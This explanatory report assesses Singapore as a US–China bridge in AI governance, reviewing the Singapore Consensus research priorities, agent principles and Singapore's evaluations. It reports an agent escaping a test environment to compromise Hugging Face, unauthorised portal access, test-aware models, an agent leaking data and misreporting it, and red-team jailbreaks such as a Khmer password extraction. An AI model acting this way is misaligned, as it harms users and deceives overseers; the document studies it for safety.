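# Singapore as a bridge between the United States and China in AI governance

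## What would a bridge state do for an AI treaty?

A bridge state is a country that both sides of a rivalry trust enough to use as host, go-between, chair or drafter. Singapore, a city-state of about six million people in Southeast Asia, has close economic ties with both the United States and China, and it gives American forces access to its bases. It also hosted the meetings behind the Singapore Consensus, two reports in which scientists, including Americans and Chinese, listed priorities for AI safety research. Because of this record, some researchers and commentators see Singapore as a possible bridge state for AI governance.

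American and Chinese companies build most of the world's leading AI systems, so an agreement that left out either country would miss much of what it was supposed to govern. As of late 2026, no treaty on AI binds both. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on the subject. CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026) described them that month as exploring ways to manage the technology's risks while competing over models, chips and supply chains.

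Getting from talks to a treaty takes several kinds of work, and a country can be good at one and useless at another.

| Job | What it consists of | What it demands most |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Supplying the venue, visas and security | Money, competent officials, and enough trust that both delegations will come |
| Carrying messages | Passing on offers that a government does not want to make openly | Access to both leaderships and a reputation for discretion |
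| Chairing | Setting the agenda, deciding who meets whom, often writing the compromise text | Procedural skill and the confidence of every delegation |
| Drafting | Writing the first text from which others negotiate | Legal and technical knowledge |
| Serving as secretariat | Keeping records and receiving reports once the treaty is in force | Permanent staff, secure systems, steady funding |
| Winning ratifications | Getting each state's own institutions to accept the treaty as law | Political power inside that state |

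A chair acts for the conference, while a lead drafter is usually a government or official body with its own aims. Other delegations read the drafter's text with those aims in mind. The two roles are easy to confuse because a chair will often propose a text when talks stall. A Singaporean chair who slipped Singapore's preferences into a compromise would lose the other delegations' trust fairly quickly.

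### One clause, from draft to law

Suppose negotiators want states to tell each other when an AI system goes badly wrong. Singapore's government has asked for something of the kind: according to The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026), Senior Minister of State Tan Kiat How called in September for agreements on incident reporting and for communication channels that stay open even when competition is intense. An invented first draft might read:

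> Each party shall report serious AI incidents to the other parties without delay.

Almost every word of that needs work, especially "serious". The Straits Times mentioned two recent events as background to Tan's speech. In one, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that takes actions on its own) broke out of a controlled test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In the other, an agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. If the drafter defines a serious incident as one that harms computers in another country, the Medicare case counts, but the Hugging Face case arguably does not, because OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies. That definition would then leave out the case in which the agent escaped from its test. If the definition instead covers every such escape, wherever the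 harm occurs, states must report events inside their own laboratories, including laboratories that work for their armed forces.

Choosing between those definitions requires people who know how developers test and monitor their systems to work with people who know treaty law. A small state can employ or borrow both. Its limited military power would not make its first draft any worse, though it might affect how other governments receive the draft.

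Suppose that, when bargaining begins, the American delegation fears that incident reports will expose its companies' methods, and the Chinese delegation fears that a duty to report will grow into a right to inspect. Both positions are invented but ordinary. Neither delegation wants to say in open session what it would accept, but each might tell a go-between. The chair can then offer the compromise as the chair's own, so that neither delegation has to be the one that gave way. The compromise might require a first notice to the secretariat within 72 hours and a fuller account within 90 days, with no duty to hand over source code or military information and no inspections.

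That service is useful, and a diplomat from a small country can perform it as well as anyone. But the exemption for military information could cancel half the clause, and procedural skill won't remove the exemption if both powers insist on it.

Hosting does less for the treaty text than any of this, and the host is easy to replace, since Geneva could also hold the talks. In *Transcript of Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Keynote Address* (2024), Singapore's foreign minister told a university audience that if Singapore disappeared, other sites could take over many of its functions. A secretariat is harder to move once it exists. In this example its work is also sensitive, because its staff would keep a running list of both powers' AI failures that both intelligence services would want to read.

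After the delegations adopt the text, governments sign it to show that they intend to join. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed but not yet ratified must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but it need not carry out the treaty's provisions, such as any requirement to submit reports. Ratification makes the treaty legally binding on the state. To ratify, an American president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, while in China the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides.

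Singapore has no vote in the bodies that decide on ratification in the United States and China. A country can sign a treaty and leave it unratified for decades. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, and thirty years later neither had ratified it. The treaty has never entered into force because it requires ratification by both of them and 42 other named states.

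A chair's one remaining influence over this last stage is the rule on when the treaty takes effect. If the incident clause requires both powers to ratify, either can block it for everyone. If any twenty ratifications are enough, the treaty can take effect without the countries whose laboratories matter most. That version would still be of some use (Australia could report what happened to its portal), but Washington would learn nothing from it about an accident in Beijing.

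### Why Singapore

Singapore's first qualification is its small size. It cannot force a treaty on anyone, and it has an unusually strong interest in having international agreements. Balakrishnan argued that without rules, might is right, and small states usually do not survive. Singapore also depends heavily on trade, which he told parliament in February 2026 is more than three times its gross domestic product (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Speeches by MFA Political Office Holders during the Committee Of Supply Debate*, 2026). A world split into two closed blocs would hurt almost any country, but few as badly as Singapore.

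Singapore's ties with the United States are military as well as economic. A 1990 memorandum, which the two governments have extended several times, gives American forces access to Singaporean facilities, including naval bases, according to IFAIR's *Small-State Strategy in the Foreign Policy of Singapore*. In *Threading the Needle*, the political scientist Joseph Chinyong Liow (2026) put cumulative American investment in Singapore at over $467 billion in 2025, more than American investment in China, Japan and South Korea combined.

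Singapore's ties with China are mainly commercial and cultural. Since 2013, China has been Singapore's largest trading partner and Singapore has been China's largest foreign investor, according to Liow. Most Singaporeans are ethnically Chinese. The latest meeting of the two countries' joint council produced 27 agreements on subjects from finance to food security, according to Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

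Singapore's relationships with the two countries are both deep, but they differ in kind, which matters for the invented clause. Reporting AI incidents would closely resemble cybersecurity cooperation. Singapore signed three memorandums on cybersecurity with the United States in 2021, and Liow found no comparable cooperation with China. A Chinese negotiator might reasonably ask who else would see a report sent to Singapore.

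Singapore can also bring other states into a treaty through the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), a regional body of 11 states that decides by consensus. Singapore chairs ASEAN in 2027, and Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in November 2026 that the chairmanship would bring many opportunities to build bridges beyond the US–China rivalry (The Straits Times, *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both*).

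### Not choosing sides is not the same as neutrality

Journalists and analysts often call Singapore neutral. *Examining Singapore's AI Progress* (Goode, Kim and Deng, 2023), a Georgetown University study, said Singapore wanted to remain "a neutral AI hub" and advised Washington not to expect it to take sides. Foreign minister Balakrishnan rejects the word. "Our foreign policy does not aim to be neutral," he said in 2024, adding that Singapore upholds principles and says the same thing in Washington as in Beijing.

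The distinction has some content. Switzerland's neutrality is a legal status, which the European powers recognised in 1815. The Hague Conventions of 1907 set out what neutrality requires in wartime: a neutral state may not let either side move troops across its territory or use its ports as a base for naval operations. Singapore claims no such status, and its arrangement with American forces would sit very badly with one. (Sanctions are a poorer test. Singapore imposed them on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, but so did Switzerland.)

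Singapore instead offers consistency, which can be checked against its record. Balakrishnan told parliament that Singapore had objected to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, to American actions in Venezuela and to American tariffs, in each case on grounds of international law or trade rules. Singaporean leaders also spoke up for international law after an international tribunal ruled against Chinese claims in the South China Sea in 2016, though they did not name the claimants. That November, China impounded Singaporean military vehicles on their way home from exercises in Taiwan. The official reason was customs violations, Liow noted, but many observers took the seizure as a sign of China's displeasure.

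Balakrishnan says that holding to principle brings Singapore less pressure. That may be true over time, but he has a stake in the claim, and in the same February 2026 speech he warned that more pressure would come and that Singapore would sometimes suffer for its stance. Delegations can predict how a consistent treaty chair will act, but they can also put pressure on the chair's home country if it depends on trade with them.

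Scholars also call this behaviour hedging, which means keeping useful ties with two rivals so as not to depend on, or be bound to, either. Liow prefers to describe Singapore's refusal to align as an expression of sovereignty more than as a hedge. Singapore was a founding signatory of Pax Silica, an American-led grouping on AI supply chains, and in September 2026 it was weighing an invitation to WAICO, the AI cooperation body that China launched that July, as The Straits Times' *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc* (2026) reported. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from outside, because a hedger would do this and so would a sovereign state judging each offer on its merits. In July 2026 Balakrishnan put a condition on the whole policy, saying that Singapore will refuse to choose sides "for as long as we can do so", according to Singapore's Ministry of Foreign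 Affairs' *Transcript of Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's interview* (2026).

### The case for Singapore, and the doubts

Advocates start with the scientific meeting that Singapore hosted in April 2025. Two months earlier, at a summit in Paris, the United States and Britain had refused to sign a joint declaration on AI. *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash* (Davies, 2025) quotes Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who contributed to the Singapore report, as saying that Paris had left a false impression of disagreement about safety and that Singapore's government had been clever to show otherwise. He also said that companies could share their safety concerns there without sharing their "secret sauce". The meeting is good evidence that Singapore can host talks, but much weaker evidence that it can do a bridge state's other jobs, because the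 meeting produced a list of research priorities that no government had to accept.

*Pacing AI development is possible. How can Singapore contribute to this?*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, makes a more ambitious proposal. It argues that a global agreement to pace AI development would need checking mechanisms that all sides trust, and that Singapore could both convene the parties and host tests of those mechanisms. For the incident clause, that could mean running mock reports through the system for a year before anyone signs. Singapore has some practice with the groundwork. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency that writes most of the country's guidance on AI, has compared its AI governance framework with one from a Chinese state research academy. Singapore's AI testing framework has also been mapped to the main American standard for managing AI risk. The Straits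 Times described the Chinese exercise as helping businesses that work in both markets. A treaty drafter would also want to know where two systems use different words for the same thing.

Singapore also has less reason to skew a treaty's rules because it is not racing to build the most powerful AI systems. Tan said in his September speech that the country should become very good at turning AI into economic and social value instead of trying to accumulate AI capacity. Singapore still has a financial interest in the outcome, though. A report on AsiaOne said that GIC, its sovereign wealth fund, led a $30 billion fundraising round for the American developer Anthropic. Any serious AI treaty would constrain Anthropic, and a Chinese delegation would probably bring up the investment.

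The same report includes a more sceptical reading of Singapore's appeal, in which companies go there to keep both powers at a distance. Chinese start-ups move to escape their government's reach and reassure foreign customers, while American firms come for foreign engineers whom they struggle to bring into the United States. An investment executive told AsiaOne that clients are reassured when a start-up's intellectual property is in Singapore, where they believe neither government's controls apply. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, warned that one or both governments might come to see a "grey space for technology transfers" and restrict Singapore in response.

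For years, Singapore has offered firms distance from the US and Chinese governments while offering diplomats access to both. An incident-reporting treaty would put these two roles in conflict. If a Chinese company relocated to Singapore and its AI system caused a serious incident, Singapore, as the company's new home, would have to report it to the governments the company had moved there to avoid.

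Liow, who is sympathetic to Singapore's diplomacy, gives the most discouraging assessment. He judged in April 2026 that the rivalry had "severely limited" Singapore's ability to push for US–China cooperation on AI governance, whether through each government separately or through international bodies. The two powers agreed to their own talks five months later, so his judgement may already be a little out of date. But it fits the invented clause, where the go-between and the chair could help only because both delegations already wanted a deal.

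## What did scientists agree on in the Singapore Consensus reports?

The two Singapore Consensus reports came out in May 2025 and July 2026, each after a meeting in Singapore. They are relevant to whether Singapore can serve as a bridge because Americans and Chinese worked on the same texts, and Singaporean officials ran much of the process.

### How the scientists wrote them

The first meeting, on 26 April 2025, drew more than 100 participants from 11 countries. A planning committee of eight had prepared a consultation draft, and participants commented on it in writing and in person over several rounds. The final text, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* by Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), came out on 8 May, twelve days after the meeting. It came out so quickly partly because the committee had drawn on existing work, above all the International AI Safety Report,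 but also research agendas from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Britain's AI Security Institute and the American standards agency NIST.

The International AI Safety Report reviews the evidence on what AI systems can do and what risks they pose, while the Singapore reports list what scientists still need to find out. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the International AI Safety Report and also sits on the Singapore committees. Song and colleagues counted 33 governments behind the safety report. The 2026 Singapore report gives 29 national governments, which may just be a different way of counting.

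That division of labour made agreement much easier. The International AI Safety Report found that experts disagreed about the danger of people losing control of AI systems within the next several years. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest risk that deserved attention because so much was at stake. Song and colleagues quoted that finding and called for research to improve the evidence, which scientists with any of those views can support. The scientists did not have to decide how much their countries should give up to avoid the danger, as treaty negotiators would.

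The second meeting took place on 18–19 May 2026. IMDA argued on its event page, *International Scientific Exchange 2026*, that safety research needed faster investment to keep up with commercial progress in AI, and that countries would have to cooperate because resources were limited. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed this time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), the new edition, came out in July under a steering committee that had grown to 14 members.

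| Where members worked | 2025 planning committee | 2026 steering committee |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 | 4 |
| China | 2 | 5 |
| Canada | 2 | 2 |
| Singapore | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 8 | 14 |

These counts go by employer and treat Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, as Chinese. All eight original members stayed on. Of the six newcomers, three worked at Chinese institutions, two in Singapore and one at the Frontier Model Forum, an American industry body for the largest AI developers. The committee had more Chinese members than American ones, which an official in Washington might not like. But its job was to comment on a text and it had no power to commit anyone, so the balance matters less than it would in a negotiation.

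Two of the five writing coordinators for the 2025 report were IMDA officials. In 2026, the three lead writers worked at Harvard, Cambridge and Concordia AI, and IMDA officials were among the other coordinators. IMDA also supplied four of the seven members of the secretariat, which it shared with Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation. Singapore therefore has experience with hosting and secretariat work, and some experience drafting with others. The reports are weaker evidence that it could lead the drafting, since outsiders led the writing of the second one.

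### Three areas of research, then four

Song and colleagues sorted the research into risk assessment, development and control.

Risk assessment means working out how likely and how severe a harm would be. One method is the uplift study, in which researchers compare how well people with and without access to an AI system perform a task such as planning a cyberattack. Another line of work would let outside auditors examine a system without compromising anyone's secrets. Ideally, the auditors could not see the system's internal parameters, and the developer could not see which tests the auditors ran. Song and colleagues acknowledged that current testing is poor. One AI system consistently gave out bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, and nobody noticed until after its release.

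Development covers deciding how a system should behave, checking that people want this behavior, building the system, and confirming that it does what the designers specified. Deciding how it should behave is harder than it seems. For example, a chatbot trained to give answers that users approve of may learn to flatter them.

Control covers what happens once a system is in use, when people have to monitor it and step in if it misbehaves.

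Bengio and colleagues kept these areas in 2026 and added a fourth, societal resilience, which had been a subsection of control the year before. They made it a separate area because, after a year of growing misuse and malfunctions, they were convinced that prevention would not be enough. The new area includes tracking AI systems and AI-generated content across society, preparing for incidents and recovering from them, and building infrastructure for AI agents, such as ways to identify them online.

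The second report is also more urgent in tone. Bengio and colleagues warned that a major AI-assisted biological attack might be possible "within months or years". They were particularly worried about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. They estimated that these models trailed the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, and users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. A developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it, so a release in one country creates a risk in every other.

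Open-weight models were a delicate subject for the group, because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest ones. An employee of Alibaba, which releases the weights of its Qwen models, was among the contributors. Bengio and colleagues called for better testing before release, careful filtering of training data, and ways to permanently remove dangerous knowledge from a model. A Chinese developer can support those research goals without giving up anything. It would find treaty restrictions on which models it may publish harder to accept, and the report contains none.

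### Ten principles for AI agents

In 2026 the scientists added a companion report on AI agents. It shifts the focus from future research to current practice, which brings it closer to what a treaty drafter would want. Its ten principles follow an agent's life cycle.

| Stage | Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Design and development | Least privilege | Give the agent only the access its current task needs |
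| | Traceable identity | Be able to tell which agent acted, and for whom |
| | Auditability | Keep records from which investigators can reconstruct events |
| Testing and deployment | Validated deployment | Find the agent's limits before release, and release it in stages |
| | Adversarial resilience | Test it against attackers, including those who target its tools or suppliers |
| | Multi-agent stability | Stop errors from spreading between agents that work together |
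| Operation and monitoring | Runtime assurance | Check during use that it stays within its permitted behaviour |
| | Interruptibility | Keep a means of stopping it that it cannot disable |
| | Legibility | Make its reasoning open to inspection |
| | Human oversight | Require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions |

The hypothetical incident-reporting clause could work only if AI agents had traceable identities and their actions could be audited. A government that could not tell whose agent broke into a computer, or what the agent did there, would have little to report.

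For each principle, Bengio and colleagues compared what authorities in different countries recommend. The recommendations on least privilege are strikingly similar. Singapore's IMDA tells developers to limit the tools available to each agent. NIST, in the United States, suggests levels of trust that vary with the setting. China's industry ministry directs organisations that use agents to grant only the access a task requires and forbids them to run agents with administrator privileges. Least privilege is ordinary computer security practice, which probably explains why the three governments give similar advice.

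There is less agreement on traceable identity, although all the authorities want to know which agent did what. A 2026 guide from the Cyberspace Administration of China calls for a central registration platform where people could look up an agent's developer, declared capabilities and compliance certificate. In the United States, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence has been examining how existing identification and authorisation methods could apply to agents, which does not require a central register. Both governments could probably accept a duty to make agents identifiable, but American companies would have good reason to fight a central register.

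This comparison resembles a crosswalk, a table that matches the provisions of one governance framework to those of another, and would be useful to treaty drafters. However, Bengio and colleagues called the findings exploratory and noted that practice varies widely in maturity and is least settled where many agents interact. Even least privilege, one of the clearest points of convergence, was not yet an enforceable regulation.

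### What could rivals afford to share?

Both reports rely on the idea of an area of mutual interest, meaning safety work that competitors can share with little loss of advantage. The idea draws on a 2025 paper by Ben Bucknall and colleagues, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* Bucknall also contributed to the second report. Song and colleagues compared this kind of work to aviation safety. Boeing and Airbus compete for large orders but cooperate on safety information and standards. Sharing the cause of a crash does little to help a rival sell aircraft, and another crash would frighten passengers away from both companies.

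The comparison with aviation is a good one, but aviation has advantages that AI lacks. The 1944 Chicago Convention requires a country to hold an inquiry when a foreign aircraft has a serious accident there, and allows the aircraft's home country to send observers. A crash is also hard to hide, whereas an AI system that misbehaves inside a laboratory may leave no trace outside it. Rivals may also be willing to share only part of a line of research. Song and colleagues thought that a country might well want to warn others about a system that criminals could misuse, but that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be too sensitive to share. Testers need some of those methods to discover that a system is dangerous.

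Both reports identify incident reporting as an area of mutual interest for countries as well as companies, which gives the invented clause some scientific backing. The scientists did not solve the clause's main drafting problem, because their glossaries define "AI agent", "control" and "verification" but not "incident" or "serious incident".

#### Shared risk thresholds

A risk threshold is a level of danger at which a developer must act, and developers often define it by test results. Song and colleagues gave the example of a system that can substantially help someone carry out cyberattacks. They listed carefully defined thresholds as their first possible area of mutual interest. Bengio and colleagues repeated the point in 2026 and said explicitly that it applied to governments as well as companies.

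Neither report proposes a specific threshold. To write one into a treaty, drafters would have to decide which harmful task to test for, how to test for it, who runs the test, which tools the system may use, what score is too high, and what the developer must do if a system reaches that score. For example, a treaty might require developers to delay the release of any system that completes more than an agreed share of simulated attacks on power grid software. Each choice could favour one country's companies over another's, so most of the bargaining would remain even after agreement that thresholds are useful.

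Tests also have a technical weakness. Bengio and colleagues explained that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on what a system might do, because someone with more time or better tools may elicit worse. A test can therefore prove that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Some systems can also recognise a test and change their behaviour. When Apollo Research, a testing organisation, evaluated Claude Opus 4.6, the system's output so often mentioned being in a test that Apollo concluded its results could not offer reliable evidence about the system's real alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). Under a treaty, a government whose leading company had scored just below the threshold would have no reason to pay for a harder test.

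#### Proof without disclosure

If the United States and China agreed to limit the computing power that a developer may use to train a single model, neither would simply take the other's word that its companies had complied, or let foreign inspectors read its own companies' code. Hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are tools built into computer chips, might let them verify compliance without inspecting the code.

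In one version, called confidential computing, the chips hide a computation even from the company that owns the data centre. The user can choose to release an attestation, a signed digital statement about what ran on the chips. A developer could give inspectors an attestation that a training run stayed under the limit, and inspectors could check the signature without seeing the model.

Song and colleagues already thought in 2025 that such mechanisms could help verify international agreements. Bengio and colleagues went further, classing them as an area of mutual interest and listing them among a few research directions that matter for every kind of AI risk. They described tools that companies "or even state actors" could use to prove they were keeping their commitments. This is the most valuable item in either report for a treaty, because it addresses the fear, shared by both delegations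 in the invented negotiation, that required reporting will be used for spying.

The tools are not ready. Engineers still have to make them efficient and fit them into working data centres, and both reports make the benefits conditional on successful implementation. Even a finished system would cover only the chips that have it. A secret data centre full of other chips would issue no attestations, so inspectors would need another way to find it. Both governments would also have to trust whoever makes the chips and protects the keys that sign the attestations, and cryptography cannot provide that trust.

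Developers also tend to use their most capable models internally before anyone outside sees them. Bengio and colleagues wrote that outsiders' lack of awareness of this use could be a barrier to international agreements. They proposed secure systems that would alert authorities when internal use passed a regulatory threshold. This proposal also depends on agreement about the threshold.

### Whose consensus was it?

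Press coverage made the first meeting sound more official than it was. Euronews (2025) reported that leaders from 11 countries had attended, including the United States and China. But Song and colleagues listed participants from 11 countries and stated that contributors spoke as individuals and did not necessarily represent their employers. The second report carries the same disclaimer. A Tsinghua University researcher who endorsed shared thresholds in Singapore therefore did not commit the Chinese government to them, nor did an OpenAI employee who endorsed them commit OpenAI.

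The process behind the reports was looser than descriptions of the 2025 text imply. According to the website of the Singapore Conference on AI, as the organisers called the 2025 event, the text aimed to demonstrate "substantial consensus" on important areas of research. *Strengthening global AI safety*, a later article by IMDA officials on the OECD's AI policy site, describes it as reflecting the shared priorities of over 100 experts. Participants commented and the organisers revised, but neither report's account of the process mentions a vote. People who disliked a passage could ask for changes, but readers cannot tell how many still disliked it at the end.

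Bengio and colleagues admitted that contributors disagreed about how to prioritise the research objectives, which is a large exception for a list of priorities. This suggests that the group agreed more on what belonged on the list than on what should come first. Agreeing on what to include is easier, because adding a topic takes nothing away from anyone until somebody has to divide a budget. The organisers also chose a fairly sympathetic group, many of whom work on AI safety for a living. Neither contributor list includes Yann LeCun, probably the best-known scientific critic of the idea that AI could escape human control.

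Policy research was outside the scope of both reports, and the second describes itself as "not a policy document". The 2026 edition still includes a guide for policymakers that sorts the research into seven areas, from cyber misuse to child safety. Its executive summary urges the leaders of the AI powers to agree on sharing information, and its conclusion argues that an adversarial race between global powers serves no nation's population. The American and Chinese contributors apparently found these mild political opinions acceptable. The report does not say what states should promise each other or what should happen if they break the promise.

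The contributors drafted the second report in English and listed this among its limitations. A treaty would need an equally authoritative Chinese text, and Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. Both ideas can appear together in the reports, but in a treaty the choice between them could determine whether a clause covers accidents, spying or both.

### Companies joined from China, but officials did not join from Washington

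The 2025 list included several Chinese institutions, among them Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body. It included none of China's large technology companies. In 2026, employees of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei contributed, but nobody from DeepSeek did. Two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, also contributed. IMDA has compared CAICT's AI framework with its own.

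Both reports list contributors from the American companies Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Bringing together contributors from Huawei and OpenAI on one text was a notable achievement, because the United States has restricted Huawei's access to American technology since 2019.

No American federal agency appears in either report's list of contributors. In 2025 the only contributor from any level of American government worked for New York City's technology office, and in 2026 there were none. The closest was Elham Tabassi, who had led NIST's work on its AI risk framework but contributed from the Brookings Institution, a think tank. By contrast, staff from the European Union's AI Office and from the British, Japanese and South Korean AI safety or security institutes contributed to both reports, and an official from India's technology ministry contributed to the second.

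The lists cover only contributors, so an American official could have attended without being listed. The first report drew on a research agenda from NIST, a US government agency, and the companion report discusses NIST's plans for agents. China's central ministries are not listed either, but CAICT directly connects one of them to the discussion. Singapore has therefore shown that it can bring American scientists and companies together with Chinese scientists, companies and at least one Chinese state body. A treaty conference would also need American officials with instructions from Washington, and neither report shows that Singapore can get them to come.

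### What became of the priorities

The organisers always meant the work to continue. On its page for the 2025 report, the Singapore AI Safety Institute called the text a living document and invited further views. Every original committee member returned for the second edition, which had more Chinese participation than the first. Their return is a reasonable sign that they trust Singapore as a host.

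There is much less evidence that anyone has used the priorities. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo* (2026), Singapore's digital development minister told the May meeting that offers of funding for the research had encouraged the government, but she did not name a funder or give a sum. She also welcomed the United Nations Development Programme, which was working with IMDA and the Singapore AI Safety Hub to connect the discussions with the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. This gives the scientists a way to reach governments, but it does not show that any government has adopted their priorities. Bengio and colleagues' executive summary mentions no grant, law or standard that came out of the first edition, though it would be a natural place to report one.

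Independent criticism is not easy to find either. Much of the readily available comment comes from people with a stake in the project, such as Teo, the IMDA officials and Max Tegmark, who sat on both committees. The lack of objections is weak evidence of quality, since a list of research topics threatens nobody's interests.

Bengio and colleagues raised what may be the most serious criticism themselves when they doubted that a lack of scientific progress was the main obstacle to managing AI's risks. Researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them, but market incentives alone had not been enough to make companies act. They asked policymakers for stronger incentives, accountability, and rules that make the leading developers report more of what they know. The contributors spoke only for themselves, so governments would have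 to impose such rules.

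## How much AI expertise and computing power does Singapore have?

If governments imposed rules on testing and reporting, somebody would have to check the results, and Singapore has a good reputation for this work. When Anthropic opened an office there in October 2026, its co-founder Ben Mann praised the country's "long track record of investment in model testing and evaluation", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*. Mann was announcing an agreement with the government, and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund is one of his company's main investors, so his praise proves little, and Singapore's published tests are better evidence.

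### The AI Safety Institute

In May 2024, IMDA made a research centre at Nanyang Technological University the country's AI Safety Institute, according to NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). The centre had been running since October 2022 on a $50 million government grant for research into digital trust, which includes secure data sharing as well as AI safety. Singapore AISI's *About Us* gives no staff number or separate budget for AI safety. The nearest figure is a goal of developing 100 researchers across digital trust. IMDA sets the institute's basic policy and represents it abroad.

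The institute concentrates on testing AI agents and AI in different languages. It worked with Japan on safety across languages, and with Canada on whether AI systems that grade other systems are consistent across languages. In a larger exercise with testers from seven other governments and the European Commission, it led the work on data leakage and fraud, while Britain's institute led the work on cybersecurity. The institute's account of its joint tests lists no American or Chinese partner.

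### Twelve ordinary tasks

The institute's most detailed joint test so far checked whether AI agents leak sensitive information during routine work, with no attacker involved. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports the results from Singapore and South Korea. Each country's institute wrote six tasks. In one, an agent had to brief new employees using their predecessors' files, which also contained passwords and health information. In another, it had to copy software settings from a private project to a public one without copying the secret keys.

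The agents in these tests repeatedly reasoned about the next step, used a tool such as email or a database, and read the result. A separate AI model played the user and, with different instructions, graded the full record of each run against 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria per task. Some criteria covered correctness (did the agent do the job?) and others safety (did it handle the data properly?). If an agent never reached a risky step, the safety criterion for that step did not count, so an agent that failed to send an email got no credit for keeping secrets out of it.

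The institutes tested two closed models and one open-weight model, none of which they named. Each model attempted every task ten times in Singapore's test environment and ten times in South Korea's, for a total of 720 runs. Between 15.0% and 58.3% of runs were fully correct and fully safe, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the environment. Scores on the individual criteria were much higher, at 74–94% for correctness and 80–100% for safety. A typical failed run therefore went wrong on only a few points, though even a single error, such as leaking a password, can cause harm.

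Correctness and safety scores differed most clearly in a task about a late laptop delivery. The simulated customer kept asking for the supplier's name and prices, which the agent was not allowed to disclose. In Singapore's environment, two of the models met every correctness criterion in every run, but none of those runs was fully safe. The third model met every safety criterion but scored slightly lower on correctness.

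In the refund task, an agent's written reasoning included the rule against telling a customer about internal risk flags. The agent then listed the flags in its next messages to the customer and claimed in its closing summary that it had not revealed them. A company that relied on such summaries would not know it had anything to report under the invented incident clause, because the evidence was in the full record of the run.

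Human reviewers checked a tenth of the runs. They agreed with the automated grader on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in South Korea's, which is good for this sort of grading. Results were less consistent between the two environments. On Singapore's six tasks, the best model was fully correct and safe in 58.3% of runs in Singapore's environment and 35.0% in South Korea's. Its safety scores were almost identical in both, so nearly all of the gap came from how often it finished the task. Some of the gap may be due to chance, because the comparison used only 60 runs in each environment.

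This complicates the use of the shared risk thresholds that scientists endorsed in the Singapore Consensus. Two friendly institutes used the same tasks, models and grader, and still got quite different results. If a treaty set a limit of 50% on some dangerous task, a gap like this could put a model over the limit in one country's laboratory and under it in the other's. Baek and colleagues reported the problem openly, which counts in favour of their work. But they tested the models through the interfaces companies offer customers, so the test does not show that Singapore can examine a system still in development.

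### The red-teaming challenges

Red-teamers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. Singapore's first red-teaming challenge, in late 2024, brought together 54 experts from nine Asian countries, including China, to look for stereotypes (IMDA, 2025). The second, in January 2026, had more than 80 experts from 14 Asia-Pacific countries. Concordia AI, which also helped run the Singapore Consensus process, was the Chinese partner.

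IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes a challenge in which participants had three hours to extract hidden passwords from seven simulated applications, each in both English and a language of their own region. IMDA then calculated how many attempts succeeded.

| Type of attack | How it works | Success in English | Success in regional languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic asymmetry | Uses wording whose intent the system misses in some languages | 48% | 59% |
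| Token sensitivity | Alters or encodes text so that filters miss it | 22% | 53% |
| Social and cultural bypass | Invokes authority, politeness or local customs | 38% | 26% |
| Instructional displacement | Wraps the request in another task | 46% | 47% |

In one case, Cambodian participants asked in English for hints about a password, and the application did not reveal it. When they said in Khmer that they were learning the language and asked for the word that solved the level, the application gave them the password, "sunflower", and congratulated them on learning Khmer.

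IMDA admitted that the Khmer request was subtler, so language may not explain the whole difference. Participants also solved the same puzzles in both languages, and practice could have affected the results. IMDA wrote that the English applications could effectively identify the intent behind linguistic attacks, which was generous because nearly half of those attacks worked. The challenge still found a weakness that English-only testing would miss, and a treaty between the United States and China would need tests that work in at least English and Chinese.

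### Models and people

The applications in the challenge ran on Google's Gemma 3 and on a version of SEA-LION built from it. SEA-LION, short for Southeast Asian Languages in One Network, is a family of language models from AI Singapore, a national research programme. Crypto News Navigator, a weak source, reports that an October 2025 version works with Alibaba's Qwen and that the project's cost is S$70 million. Singapore's engineers have therefore adapted both American and Chinese models, which is useful experience for comparing the two countries' systems. But adapting a finished model is much easier than training a leading one, and it teaches engineers little about how a developer might hide a training run.

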